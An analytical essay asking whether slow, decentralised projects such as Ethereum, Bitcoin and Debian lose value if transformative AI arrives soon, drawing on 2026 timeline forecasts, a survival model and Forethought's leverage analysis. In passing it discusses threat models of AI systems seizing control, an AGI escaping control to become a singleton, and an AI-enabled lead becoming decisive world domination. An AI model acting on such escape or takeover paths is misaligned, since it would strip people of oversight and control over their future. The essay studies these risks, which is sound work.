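# Does slow, decentralised development lose its value if transformative AI arrives within a few years?

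## What are slow, decentralised projects, and why might advanced AI make them pointless?

A slow, decentralised project is open to all, no single party controls it, and its participants deliberately change it slowly. The best-known examples are public blockchains such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, which are shared ledgers that thousands of computers keep in sync. Other examples include internet protocols, community-run software and some shared research. People build these projects to last for decades and accept considerable delay and argument in exchange.

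The prospect of advanced AI casts doubt on whether slow, decentralised projects are worth the wait. Some AI companies and forecasters expect to see, within a few years, systems that could remake the economy and the balance of power between states. If so much could change by 2030, a project whose main benefits arrive in the 2040s looks like a strange use of time.

### Open, distributed, slow

A project is open if anyone can read its design, use it and join in without asking an owner. It is distributed if many independent parties run it and none of them can change the rules alone. It is deliberately slow if the participants make changes hard to approve, especially ones that would break what others have built on it.

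Bitcoin has all three properties. Anyone can run the software and check the ledger. The cap of 21 million coins would change only if users around the world chose to install a version that changed it, and they have shown no interest in doing so. SMTP, the standard that mail servers use to send each other messages, dates from 1982. No company owns it, and engineers have mostly extended it through optional additions so that old servers could still exchange mail with new ones. Debian is an operating system that volunteers have maintained since 1993. Its developers elect a leader every year and can overrule that leader by vote. Releases come roughly two years apart, and between them the stable edition receives little beyond security and bug fixes.

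These properties often occur together, but a project can have one without the others. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 AI model as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run its trained parameters. But DeepSeek alone decided how to train V3 and its successors, which came within months. A ledger run jointly by a dozen banks distributes control among them but is closed to everyone else. One bank's forty-year-old accounting software is slow, but neither open nor distributed.

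A project that uses a blockchain is not necessarily decentralised. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) present blockchains as a counterweight to AI, which they think tends to concentrate data, computing power and control in a few large companies. But they concede that whether a blockchain system is decentralised depends on its design and on who governs it.

Solana, a rival of Ethereum, shows that people can want openness and distribution without slowness. Its co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko wrote on 17 January 2026, in a post that ForkLog (2026) reproduces, that Solana must "never stop iterating". He agreed that it should not depend on any one group, but thought it would die if it stopped adapting to the people who use it and build on it. The distinction matters because short deadlines threaten slowness much more directly than they threaten openness or shared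 control. Somebody could therefore accept the whole worry about AI and conclude only that decentralised projects should move faster.

### Why anyone would go slowly

Yakovenko was answering Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who had set out the opposite view five days earlier. Buterin wants Ethereum to pass the "walkaway test", meaning that the network should stay usable and safe even if its maintainers leave. He wants applications on it to resemble "the hammer that once you buy it's yours" (quoted in The Defiant's *Buterin Calls for Ethereum Updates to Ensure Blockchain Outlasts Its Developers*), rather than a service that stops when the vendor loses interest. Bitcoinist's *Buterin Puts Ethereum On Notice* explains that an application cannot be more permanent than the network it runs on, so if the network needs people to keep upgrading it, its applications depend on those people too.

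Programmers use "ossification" to mean deliberately freezing a protocol's rules so that users can rely on them. Buterin wants Ethereum to be able to "ossify if we want to", but he does not ask for the freeze itself. Ethereum's usefulness must therefore no longer depend on features that nobody has added yet. The work he says must come first includes adding cryptography that quantum computers cannot break, an architecture that can carry far more traffic, and a way of agreeing on the ledger's contents that can stay decentralised for decades. After that, nearly all improvement would come from better client software (the programs that participants run) and from adjusting numerical settings.

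Defenders of slow development promise three things. The first is few breaking changes, so a contract written today should still run in twenty years. The second is a set of rules that no party can rewrite, which protects users from a company, a government or a founder who changes their mind. The third is that the project should continue without its founders, as several projects have. Ian Murdock gave up the leadership of Debian in 1996, and Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, stopped communicating about two years after launching it in 2009.

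Zcash, a smaller cryptocurrency, had just shown the risk of depending on one team. The Defiant reports that a week before Buterin's post, the entire staff of the company that oversaw Zcash's development left after a dispute with the board of the nonprofit that supported the project. The coin's price fell 20 percent in a day, although the team said it would continue the same work under a new company. A one-day price move is weak evidence of whether the network worked, but it suggests that holders had placed much of their trust in particular people.

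Ethereum has not passed the test either. A commentary in Fortune (2026) welcomed Buterin's New Year's post on applications that pass the walkaway test, but also argued that the Ethereum community would need his continuing leadership. Buterin plans to do the hard work on Ethereum "over the next few years" and then have the option of freezing it. Ethereum's slowness is therefore partly a goal it has yet to reach, and the work of reaching it would take up the years in which, on the shortest forecasts, transformative AI arrives.

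### The Lindy heuristic

The case for slowness rests on the Lindy heuristic, a rule of thumb that what has lasted long will probably last longer. It is named after a New York delicatessen where comedians used to discuss how long each other's careers would last. The heuristic applies, if at all, to things with no natural lifespan, such as books, recipes and protocols, and not to people, since a ninety-year-old has fewer years ahead than a child.

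The rule holds exactly when lifetimes follow a certain kind of power law. Suppose that the chance of a protocol surviving to age *t* falls in proportion to 1/*t*². Then a protocol that has already reached age *t* will last another *s* years with probability

(*t* / (*t* + *s*))²

and its expected remaining life equals its present age. On this assumption Bitcoin, at seventeen, has about a 40 percent chance of lasting another ten years. A one-year-old competitor has less than 1 percent. The exponent of 2 is only an illustration, and nobody should read the 40 percent as a forecast for Bitcoin. What carries over to other exponents is the gap between the old protocol and the new one, which good design in the first year cannot close.

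This is because trust in fixed rules grows each time somebody could have changed them and did not. A careful user gives the promise little weight on launch day, and more after the rules have survived fifteen years of quarrels, crashes and tempting exceptions. The most cautious users therefore join last. Fortune notes that BlackRock and JPMorgan Chase launched assets that settle directly on Ethereum's main network only in the two years before January 2026, after Ethereum had already run for most of a decade. Fortune sees this as a sign of the network's security. Friendlier regulation and rising prices could also explain some of the timing, but hobbyists came first, then speculators, then banks, which is the order one would expect from the heuristic.

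An obvious weakness of the heuristic is that it extrapolates from the dangers a thing has already survived. Bitcoin has survived bans, thefts and a long fight among its developers, but that is little guide to how it would fare alongside machines that outthink everyone who maintains it.

### The objection in four premises

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Many writers also use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, a looser term for AI that can do most of what a capable person can do. Timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive.

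1. Most of such a project's value comes late.
2. Transformative AI will probably come first.
3. Its arrival settles who holds power, quickly and for good.
4. The slow project neither shapes that outcome nor keeps its value afterwards.

If all four hold, these projects will never produce most of their value, and the people working on them would do better to spend their time on something else.

The first premise comes largely from the defenders themselves. If a protocol earns trust by surviving, and the users with the most at stake wait for that trust, then the biggest benefits come late. But the premise fits some projects much better than others. A hospital that runs its servers on Debian benefits today, and nothing that happens in 2030 can undo that.

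The second premise is a forecast, on which informed people differ by decades. The third covers more than one kind of future. The extreme case is a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-maker that no rival can challenge. A multipolar outcome, in which several independent actors hold comparably powerful AI, would also satisfy the premise if those actors divided the world between them and nobody else ever joined them. The fourth premise claims that Ethereum will neither influence who ends up with power nor be useful under whoever does. A defender of Ethereum needs to refute only one of these claims, since Ethereum might be useful even if it has no influence on who holds power.

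Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each add up. A reader who gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41 percent. That is well short of proof that the work is pointless, but it is a far larger risk than most people planning a thirty-year project allow for. When transformative AI arrives and whether it locks in who holds power are the same for every project, but the timing and durability of the benefits vary, so the objection could apply to a blockchain but not to a mail standard.

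### Who has raised it

Many of the people asking this question work on decentralised projects themselves. In March 2025 Allison Duettmann, who heads the Foresight Institute, gave a talk at a San Francisco conference on paying for public goods. The institute is a non-profit founded in 1986 that funds work in AI, biotechnology and related fields, according to Funding the Commons' *Allison Duettmann* (2025). The talk's abstract, Funding the Commons' *Decentralized Scenarios Under Short AGI Timelines* (2025), assumes that AGI is two to five years away and says that most scenarios on that timeline are centralised. In the hopeful version, AI companies work closely with a government or are nationalised, and in the grim one, an AGI escapes control and becomes a singleton, a single dominant power. The abstract ends by asking whether any decentralised scenarios could work in that time.

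*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from "unipolar" to "multipolar" futures. At the unipolar end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order by surveillance. At the multipolar end, a mixture of people, AI agents and institutions cooperates through shared protocols and norms. Arrangements such as a few rival national projects lie in between. The essay argues that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get, but admits that few coherent visions of them exist. Much of the fourth premise's appeal comes from this gap, because the short scenarios people usually discuss leave out the volunteers who maintain an open protocol, rather than showing anyone defeating them. Their absence is weak evidence, since a future with ten thousand contributors could still happen even though it is far harder to write as a plot than one with a single company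 and a single government.

### d/acc and the short-timelines critique

Buterin met a version of the objection after he had put forward a programme of his own. In November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for technological optimism, Buterin replied with Buterin (2023), *My techno-optimism*. He shared much of the enthusiasm and thought delay very costly, but he held that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He called the resulting programme d/acc, for speeding up defensive and decentralising technology in preference to technology in general. The "d", in the passage that Nielsen (2023) quotes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, stands for four things:

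- defensive: favour tools that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software;
- decentralised: do not rely on one authority to do the protecting;
- democratic: avoid plans that hand a small group great and opaque power in the hope that it will use it wisely;
- differential: bring the protective technologies forward relative to the dangerous ones, since it matters which arrive first.

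Buterin argues that decentralisation is easier to sustain where defence is easy. Small, free communities can hold out in places like mountainous Switzerland, but where attack is easy, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest. In 2023, he also ran polls asking whether people would prefer a monopoly over a technology too dangerous for general release or a ten-year delay. Across three platforms and three candidate monopolists, respondents chose delay by a wide margin. They aren't a representative sample of the public, but the results show a strong preference for delay among Buterin's own audience.

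In *d/acc*, a follow-up published after a year of responses, Buterin (2025) rejects the strategy of decentralised defence without acceleration, so d/acc should not be read as a philosophy of slowness. Part of his reason is that standing still is unstable, because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. The same reasoning counts against slow projects, including Ethereum. The walkaway test offers a partial solution, which is to freeze the bottom layer and let people move as fast as they like above it.

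The same follow-up describes the criticism that Buterin found most compelling, which came from people who work on AI safety. They said the world could build all these good things if it had half a century. But they thought AGI was likely in about three years and superintelligence in another three, so accelerating the good would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow down the bad. These critics accepted the second premise of the objection but drew a milder conclusion, that defensive and decentralised work is insufficient without time to finish it, rather than a waste. Buterin largely accepted the point and went on to discuss legal liability and an emergency brake on computing hardware. He has never committed to the short dates, and he wrote that superintelligence might take five years or fifty.

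### "Work on AGI"

The sharpest exchange came in February 2026, when Yakovenko suggested that Buterin should work on AGI. Erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, a summary of Buterin's reply, reports that he took this as a compliment. Nothing in the exchange shows that Yakovenko holds all four premises, and he runs a blockchain himself. Still, his suggestion matches the objection's practical conclusion that a talented person should leave the slow project and go where the outcome will be decided.

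Buterin replied on 9 February that the phrase itself contained an error. RNWY's *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as saying that it suggests doing what "someone else will do anyway two months later", the main difference being who ends up on top. Coinspeaker (2026) quotes him as adding that Ethereum and his view of AGI are about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration of the arrow".

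The argument about two months is a good one for most technologies. If a rival laboratory would soon make the same advance, joining the race only brings its benefits a few weeks earlier, while work that nobody else would do might achieve much more. But the argument depends on the third premise being false. If the arrival of transformative AI permanently settles who holds power, then all that matters is who ends up on top, and two months could decide it. Buterin cannot dismiss this concern as vanity, because according to Erdscribe's summary, the outcomes he wants to avoid include a world in which human power structures permanently disempower everyone else.

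He has a better reply available, and most of his post goes into it. It is aimed at the fourth premise, and consists of four ways in which Ethereum might affect how AI develops:

- tools that let people use AI models privately, without trusting the company that runs them;
- a payment and deposit system through which AI agents with different owners can hire one another, so that coordination does not have to happen inside one firm;
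- AI models on a user's own machine that check code and transactions, a job that people were always supposed to do for themselves and almost never did;
- AI assistance for markets and voting schemes that have so far demanded more human attention than anyone could give.

Some of this already exists. A standard called ERC-8004, which lets AI agents find, pay and review one another, was live on Ethereum's main network by early February. But a system for agents to hire each other is still far from a say in who controls the most capable models, and how much closer Ethereum's developers could get depends on how many years they have.

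## How much value does a slow project lose when timelines shorten?

Ethereum's developers might have two years before transformative AI arrives, or more than twenty. Informed people still disagreed by that much at the end of 2026, even after several prominent forecasters moved their dates forward in November. The expected value of a slow project depends on both when transformative AI arrives and how much of the work would still be useful afterwards.

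### The forecasts of late 2026

The November revisions followed a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that the acceleration is hard to dispute only if Anthropic's unreleased models are counted.

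Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

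These are big changes for one week. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines, and even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. All three revisions shortened timelines, but Kokotajlo's had lengthened before that and could lengthen again.

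People at the leading companies give similar dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Ten months earlier he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, which also reports that he chose some of his urgent language to get governments to take the subject seriously. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to match or beat the best human expert in almost every field by about the end of 2027. This is his personal forecast, not the company's, according to Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'*.

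Other forecasts are much later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel uses a demanding standard, which Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes as outperforming the top tenth of professionals at 90 percent of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, uses a lower standard, AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

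Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. In a list of questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that predates METR's report, the median date was September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 2030 for a stronger version. The weak version requires a single system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, such as answering SAT maths questions from a picture or exploring every room of an old video game, according to The Decoder. The stronger one also requires robotic skills and a passed Turing test, according to Longterm Wiki. A machine could meet the weak standard without changing the world much. Definitions matter even among specialists. In an October survey of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22 percent said that AGI already exists, while 52 percent thought it would take a fundamental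 breakthrough to get there. The annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, as Lee points out.

People disagree about how to read the evidence as well as about definitions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This weakens the 2050 figure. But Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests overstate what AI systems can do, because real research is messier. He finds that the length of tasks that AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the influential forecasts implied. Both could be right, since AI can beat expectations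 on tests and still disappoint at work. Naam's criticism also applies to METR's estimate, which relies on tests.

The date that matters for a slow project is when its benefits stop arriving as planned. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a threshold close to this, which is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Alexander uses "diffusion gap" for the time between the arrival of AGI and the point when AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks this gap is as likely as not to exceed ten years. The gap gives a payment network extra time if the network loses its purpose only when the economy changes, but it may give none if the network loses its purpose when one company or government uses AI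 to take control.

### A model of the loss

Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, and call that chance *h*. The probability that it has not arrived after *m* years is (1 − *h*)^*m*. If the median wait is *M* years, then (1 − *h*)^*M* equals one half. Substituting gives the probability that a project which takes *m* years to mature will get there first:

*S* = 2^(−*m*/*M*)

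Now set the value of the mature project in an unchanged world at 1. If AI arrives first, a share *c* of that value remains. This is the carry-over, and it depends on whether anyone still needs what the project provides. The expected value is

*S* + (1 − *S*)*c*

which is the same as *c* + (1 − *c*)*S*. So timelines threaten only the share 1 − *c*. A project with full carry-over loses nothing, however soon AI comes.

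The break-even columns below compare a slow project that matures in eight years with a fast one that matures in two. They show how many times as good the slow project would have to be, once mature, to have the same expected value, if both have the same carry-over.

| Median wait *M* | *S*, slow project | *S*, fast project | Break-even at *c* = 0 | Break-even at *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.004 | 0.25 | 64 | 1.2 |
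| 3 years | 0.16 | 0.63 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 0.57 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 24 years | 0.79 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3, 10 or 24 years, equally likely | 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A three-year median is close to what Hassabis expects, ten years is a little shorter than Ord's estimate, and 24 years matches the expert panel's 2050. Giving the three medians equal weight is arbitrary, but it produces a median wait of about eight years, close to Alexander's 2034.

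A person who is sure of the three-year median should drop the slow project unless it is four times as good as the fast one or carries over well. A person who gives all three medians equal weight needs it to be only 1.6 times as good. The slow project can lose most of its value under the three-year median, but that doesn't reduce its value under the other two, where it usually finishes. Treating a broad forecast as a single early date can therefore lead someone to drop a slow project worth keeping.

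Shorter timelines can make speed matter more or less, depending on how much of a project's value carries over. Cutting the median wait from three years to one raises the break-even from 4 to 64 at *c* = 0, but lowers it from 1.4 to 1.2 at *c* = 0.5. In the second case, even the fast project will probably finish too late, so most of the value of both projects is what carries over, and speed makes less difference. Someone who believes the shortest forecasts therefore has more reason to ask how useful a project would be after transformative AI arrives than how quickly it can finish.

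### What the model leaves out

The yearly chance that transformative AI arrives is unlikely to be constant. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an impact and that there is a 1 in 5 chance transformative AI arrives before then, so a new book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. This is the model with *c* set to zero. But a constant yearly chance with Ord's twelve-year median would leave only 75 percent, so he must think AI is somewhat less likely to arrive in the next five years than a constant chance implies. Lifland and colleagues instead think an unusually large share of the chance falls in the next year or so. In the extreme case, where AI arrives either in 2027 or not for decades, the two-year project and the eight-year project have almost the same chance of finishing in time, and the faster project's advantage nearly disappears.

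Uncertainty about *M* also makes the yearly chance of transformative AI fall as time passes. If eight years go by without it, the probability that *M* is three years falls from a third to about a tenth in the mixed case.

The model also assumes that a project delivers nothing until it matures. That is roughly true of a new cryptographic standard, which no one can use until it is finished, but not of Debian, which people already use. With a three-year median, a project that delivers its value evenly over eight years would on average deliver about 46 percent of it before AI arrives, compared with 16 percent if all the value came at the end. Splitting a long project into stages that are useful on their own could therefore recover much of the loss, where the work allows it.

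The formula's largest omission is the effect the project might have on how AI's arrival goes; it only counts the effect of AI's arrival on the project. Buterin's reply to Yakovenko rested on the hope that the project would have such an effect. If private ways of using AI models or payment systems for AI agents made the transition go better, an unfinished version might be worth more than everything Ethereum would do in a world without advanced AI. To include this, the formula would need a term for how much the work changes the odds of a good outcome, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that for any blockchain.

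### Why age stops protecting a protocol

The Lindy heuristic works for dangers that vary from one project to another, such as bugs and quarrels. Transformative AI is a danger that all projects share and none has yet faced, so Bitcoin's age is no evidence that it would survive transformative AI better than a network that started last year.

Shorter timelines greatly reduce how long a slow project can expect to last. Under the power law used earlier to illustrate the heuristic, a seventeen-year-old protocol can expect to last seventeen more years, and a one-year-old protocol one more. If transformative AI has a median arrival time of three years and ends both protocols, those expectations fall to about three years for the older one and eight months for the younger. The older protocol's lead shrinks from sixteen years to a little over two.

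This weakens the incentive to build trust slowly. A bank choosing a network today might accept an old, clumsy one in return for decades of stability, but if it expects to use any network for only a few years, a newer one with better features becomes more attractive. The heuristic is still useful only if age is evidence of something that would also help after AI arrives, such as users who would refuse to abandon the rules under pressure.

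### Leverage

So far each scenario has counted in proportion to its probability, but the same work might do much more good in one scenario than in another. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses "leverage" to mean a strategy's expected impact if a particular timeline turns out to be true. Its paper *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the common belief in AI safety that leverage is highest if AI comes soon. The paper compares three dates for fully automated AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

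It divides impact into two kinds. Takeover impact comes from making it less likely that AI systems seize control, and equals

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if they do not, for instance by preventing a coup that uses AI, and equals

increase in that value × probability of no takeover.

Averting a takeover is worth less if a few people would then seize power anyway, and such a seizure may be more likely when the transition is sudden. People who argue for short timelines usually overlook this because they consider only the first factor of the first product.

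Two Forethought authors each estimated the value of a future without takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. One gave 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Their estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but both are highest for 2035. Slower progress gives institutions more warning, which raises the value for 2035, while the growing chance that an authoritarian state leads in AI lowers it for 2045. On these figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

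Forethought thinks researchers with the right experience who can start now may well meet that threshold, so it advises them to focus on the short end of a two-to-ten-year range. It advises funders to focus on the longer end, because they would struggle to spend large sums effectively by the end of 2027. For trajectory work, it tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more, since takeover is less likely on those timelines and the improvements are more likely to matter as a result. Forethought calls all these judgements rough and says it could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day. Its division into two kinds of impact deserves more confidence than its numbers.

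Most of what Buterin hopes for from Ethereum would count as trajectory impact, since it concerns who has power in a world that people still control. For that kind of impact, Forethought favours the longer timelines. Many projects aimed at 2045 can wait until 2035, but a protocol whose value rests on a long record of unchanged rules has to start earlier, because it needs those years to build the record.

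Leverage can be added to the survival model as a weight on each scenario, just like probability. Suppose success counts three times as much in the scenario with the three-year median as in the other two. At *c* = 0, the slow project must then be 2.0 times as good as the fast one to break even, up from 1.6. If success counts three times as much in the 24-year scenario instead, the figure drops to 1.4. Reasonable disagreement about leverage can therefore change the break-even figure as much as going from zero to half carry-over, which lowers it from 1.6 to 1.2.

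### The case for concentrating on short timelines

There are good reasons to give the early scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, only people already working on the problem will have had time to prepare, so each of them will account for a larger share of the total effort. If it arrives in 2045, governments and thousands of later researchers will have joined them. The first few people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the same number added to a crowded one.

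Forethought grants this point, and also that takeover risk is probably higher if AI comes soon, so there is more risk to reduce. It adds that people concerned about AI safety now have close ties to the leading companies, and would probably lose much of that influence if a government took over the work or China took the lead. It counters that money and skilled people accumulate over time. The effective altruism community, from which many of these researchers come, has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year.

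November's news strengthens the case. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, lower than the AI Futures Project does, but he still thinks a plan that assumes more time is a bad one. This counts against the eight-year project. If losing control of AI would destroy nearly everything of value, including the project itself, then a small reduction in that risk could outweigh a large improvement to a protocol.

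The argument is much stronger for some people than for others. An engineer who could move to securing AI companies against theft, or to testing their models, gives up little by leaving a blockchain. An expert in governing volunteer software projects might spend two of the crucial years learning a new field. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, which is enough to meet the factor of 1.6, or even 2.0, that the slow project needed above.

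Mowshowitz also thinks it is a bad plan to bet everything on 2027 and have no fallback if the decisive events come later.

### Planning as a portfolio

Ord thinks almost everyone should consider a wide range of arrival dates plausible, because too many well-informed people disagree for a narrow forecast to be reasonable, and because the forecasters' own ranges are wide. For example, before November's revision, Kokotajlo's median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord wants people to treat their combined work as a portfolio, with some of it aimed at an early arrival and some at a late one.

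People who share the same forecast can still do better as a group by dividing their work between short and long projects. Suppose a thousand people all think there is a 60 percent chance of transformative AI within five years. If they all plan for the likeliest case, they all choose two-year projects. The last few hundred then add little to work that is already crowded, and nobody prepares for the 40 percent chance that there is time to do something bigger.

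Some of the most valuable work needs that time. Ord lists founding a research field, building an organisation, training students and writing a book. In 2009, he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members, and Ord credits it with thousands of times the impact he would have had by donating alone. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. His estimate is informal, and the example may be unrepresentative because people tend to remember successful organisations, but the estimate is consistent with the break-even figures.

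A slow project belongs in Ord's portfolio only if it would be very valuable given enough time to mature. The portfolio is also meant to help the AI transition go well, which many blockchains do not attempt. His advice depends on what everyone else is doing. He suspects that people already working on the transition focus too much on short timelines, while the rest of the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving early. Most contributors to Ethereum, Bitcoin and Debian are closer to the second group. For them, the portfolio argument supports moving some people and money to work that would help within two or three years, and keeping enough maintainers on long-term work to finish it if AI arrives late.

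## Could one developer or state pull decisively ahead?

The objection's third premise, that transformative AI quickly and permanently settles who holds power, is easiest to believe if one company or government gets far ahead of everyone else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it was large enough for its holder to overcome all rivals combined and achieve "complete world domination".

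No developer or state is close to a decisive lead today. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 65, 62 and 61 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with open-weight models well behind. The companies may be holding back better models, so the true gaps could be wider. Still, anyone who expects a decisive advantage has to explain how a lead of a few months would become one.

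### From automated research to power

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. In the simplest version, a company trains a model good enough to do its researchers' work, runs thousands of copies, and uses their discoveries to train a better model, which does the work even faster. The first company to do this has the best researchers in the world a few months before anyone else, at a time when a few months of research achieves the most.

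The leader then has to turn better AI into power over others. *2025 letter* (Wang, 2025) describes two ways this might happen. The AI could launch cyberattacks that cripple an adversary's military command, or improve itself until the lab or state that controls it has a scientific lead nobody can close. A leader might also design better weapons, grow its economy until it dwarfs all others, or take over its own government. Some of these would take much longer than others, which matters if the lead is short.

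### When a head start grows

Suppose a follower stays exactly four months behind the leader. If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. If capability doubles every four months, for instance, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

Now suppose that capability speeds up its own growth, so that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. Capability at time *t* is then proportional to

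1 / (*T* − *t*)

where *T* is the date on which the formula reaches infinity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Twelve months before *T*, the next doubling takes six months, and the one after that takes three. The follower is on the same curve four months later, so its capability is proportional to 1 / (*T* + 4 − *t*). Measured in months, the leader is ahead by a ratio of

1 + 4 / (*T* − *t*)

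The table compares this with steady exponential growth that starts from the same ratio.

| Time until the leader's *T* | Leader's ratio, exponential growth | Leader's ratio, growth that feeds on itself |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 months | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1 month | 1.33 | 5 |
| 1 week | 1.33 | about 18 |

The follower never slows down and is never more than four months behind. The ratio grows only because the leader achieves more each month than the month before.

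Capability can't become infinite, so the curve has to flatten before *T*. Suppose it flattens at the level the leader reaches one month before *T*. The leader is then five times as capable as the follower, but the follower keeps improving. The leader is only three times as capable after two months, and after four months the follower reaches the same ceiling. A leader who wants a lasting advantage therefore has about four months to use its lead, either to gain power directly or to stop the follower from catching up.

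### What could bend the curve

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI progress would accelerate by itself. Suppose a company makes its algorithms 1 percent more efficient while keeping the same staff and chips. Because better algorithms make better AI researchers, efficiency may then rise faster than before. If it rises more than 1 percent faster, progress accelerates. If it rises exactly 1 percent faster, growth is exponential. Below that threshold, growth gradually slows. The curve in the table requires efficiency to rise 2 percent faster.

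The feedback could be strong for a while and then weaken. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments rather than final training runs. A company that gained a million AI researchers wouldn't gain a matching supply of chips. Experiments also take time. For capability to follow the curve one month before *T*, it would have to double in two weeks, which is impossible if the next improvement depends on a month-long training run.

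Partial automation has a similar effect. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive steps and AI can improve only one of them. Even if the cost of that step falls to zero, the total cost only halves. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI cannot improve limits it.

Better algorithms may also be of little use without more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs much more than small ones. A leader with better algorithms might therefore have to wait for new data centres. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

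Copying and theft shorten the lag. If the follower steals the leader's methods and cuts its delay from four months to one, the leader's ratio one month before *T* is 2 rather than 5. Followers can also learn from published results, hire the leader's staff, or train on the outputs of its models. But secrets might become easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking. The leader could also lengthen the lag by earning more money than its rivals and spending it on chips.

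### Is the feedback loop running?

Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figures that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code by mid-2026, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding tool. Cunningham and colleagues take two more figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in a comparison of research decisions in April, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. The comparison of decisions is more informative, since a company can write eight times as much code without making eight times as much progress.

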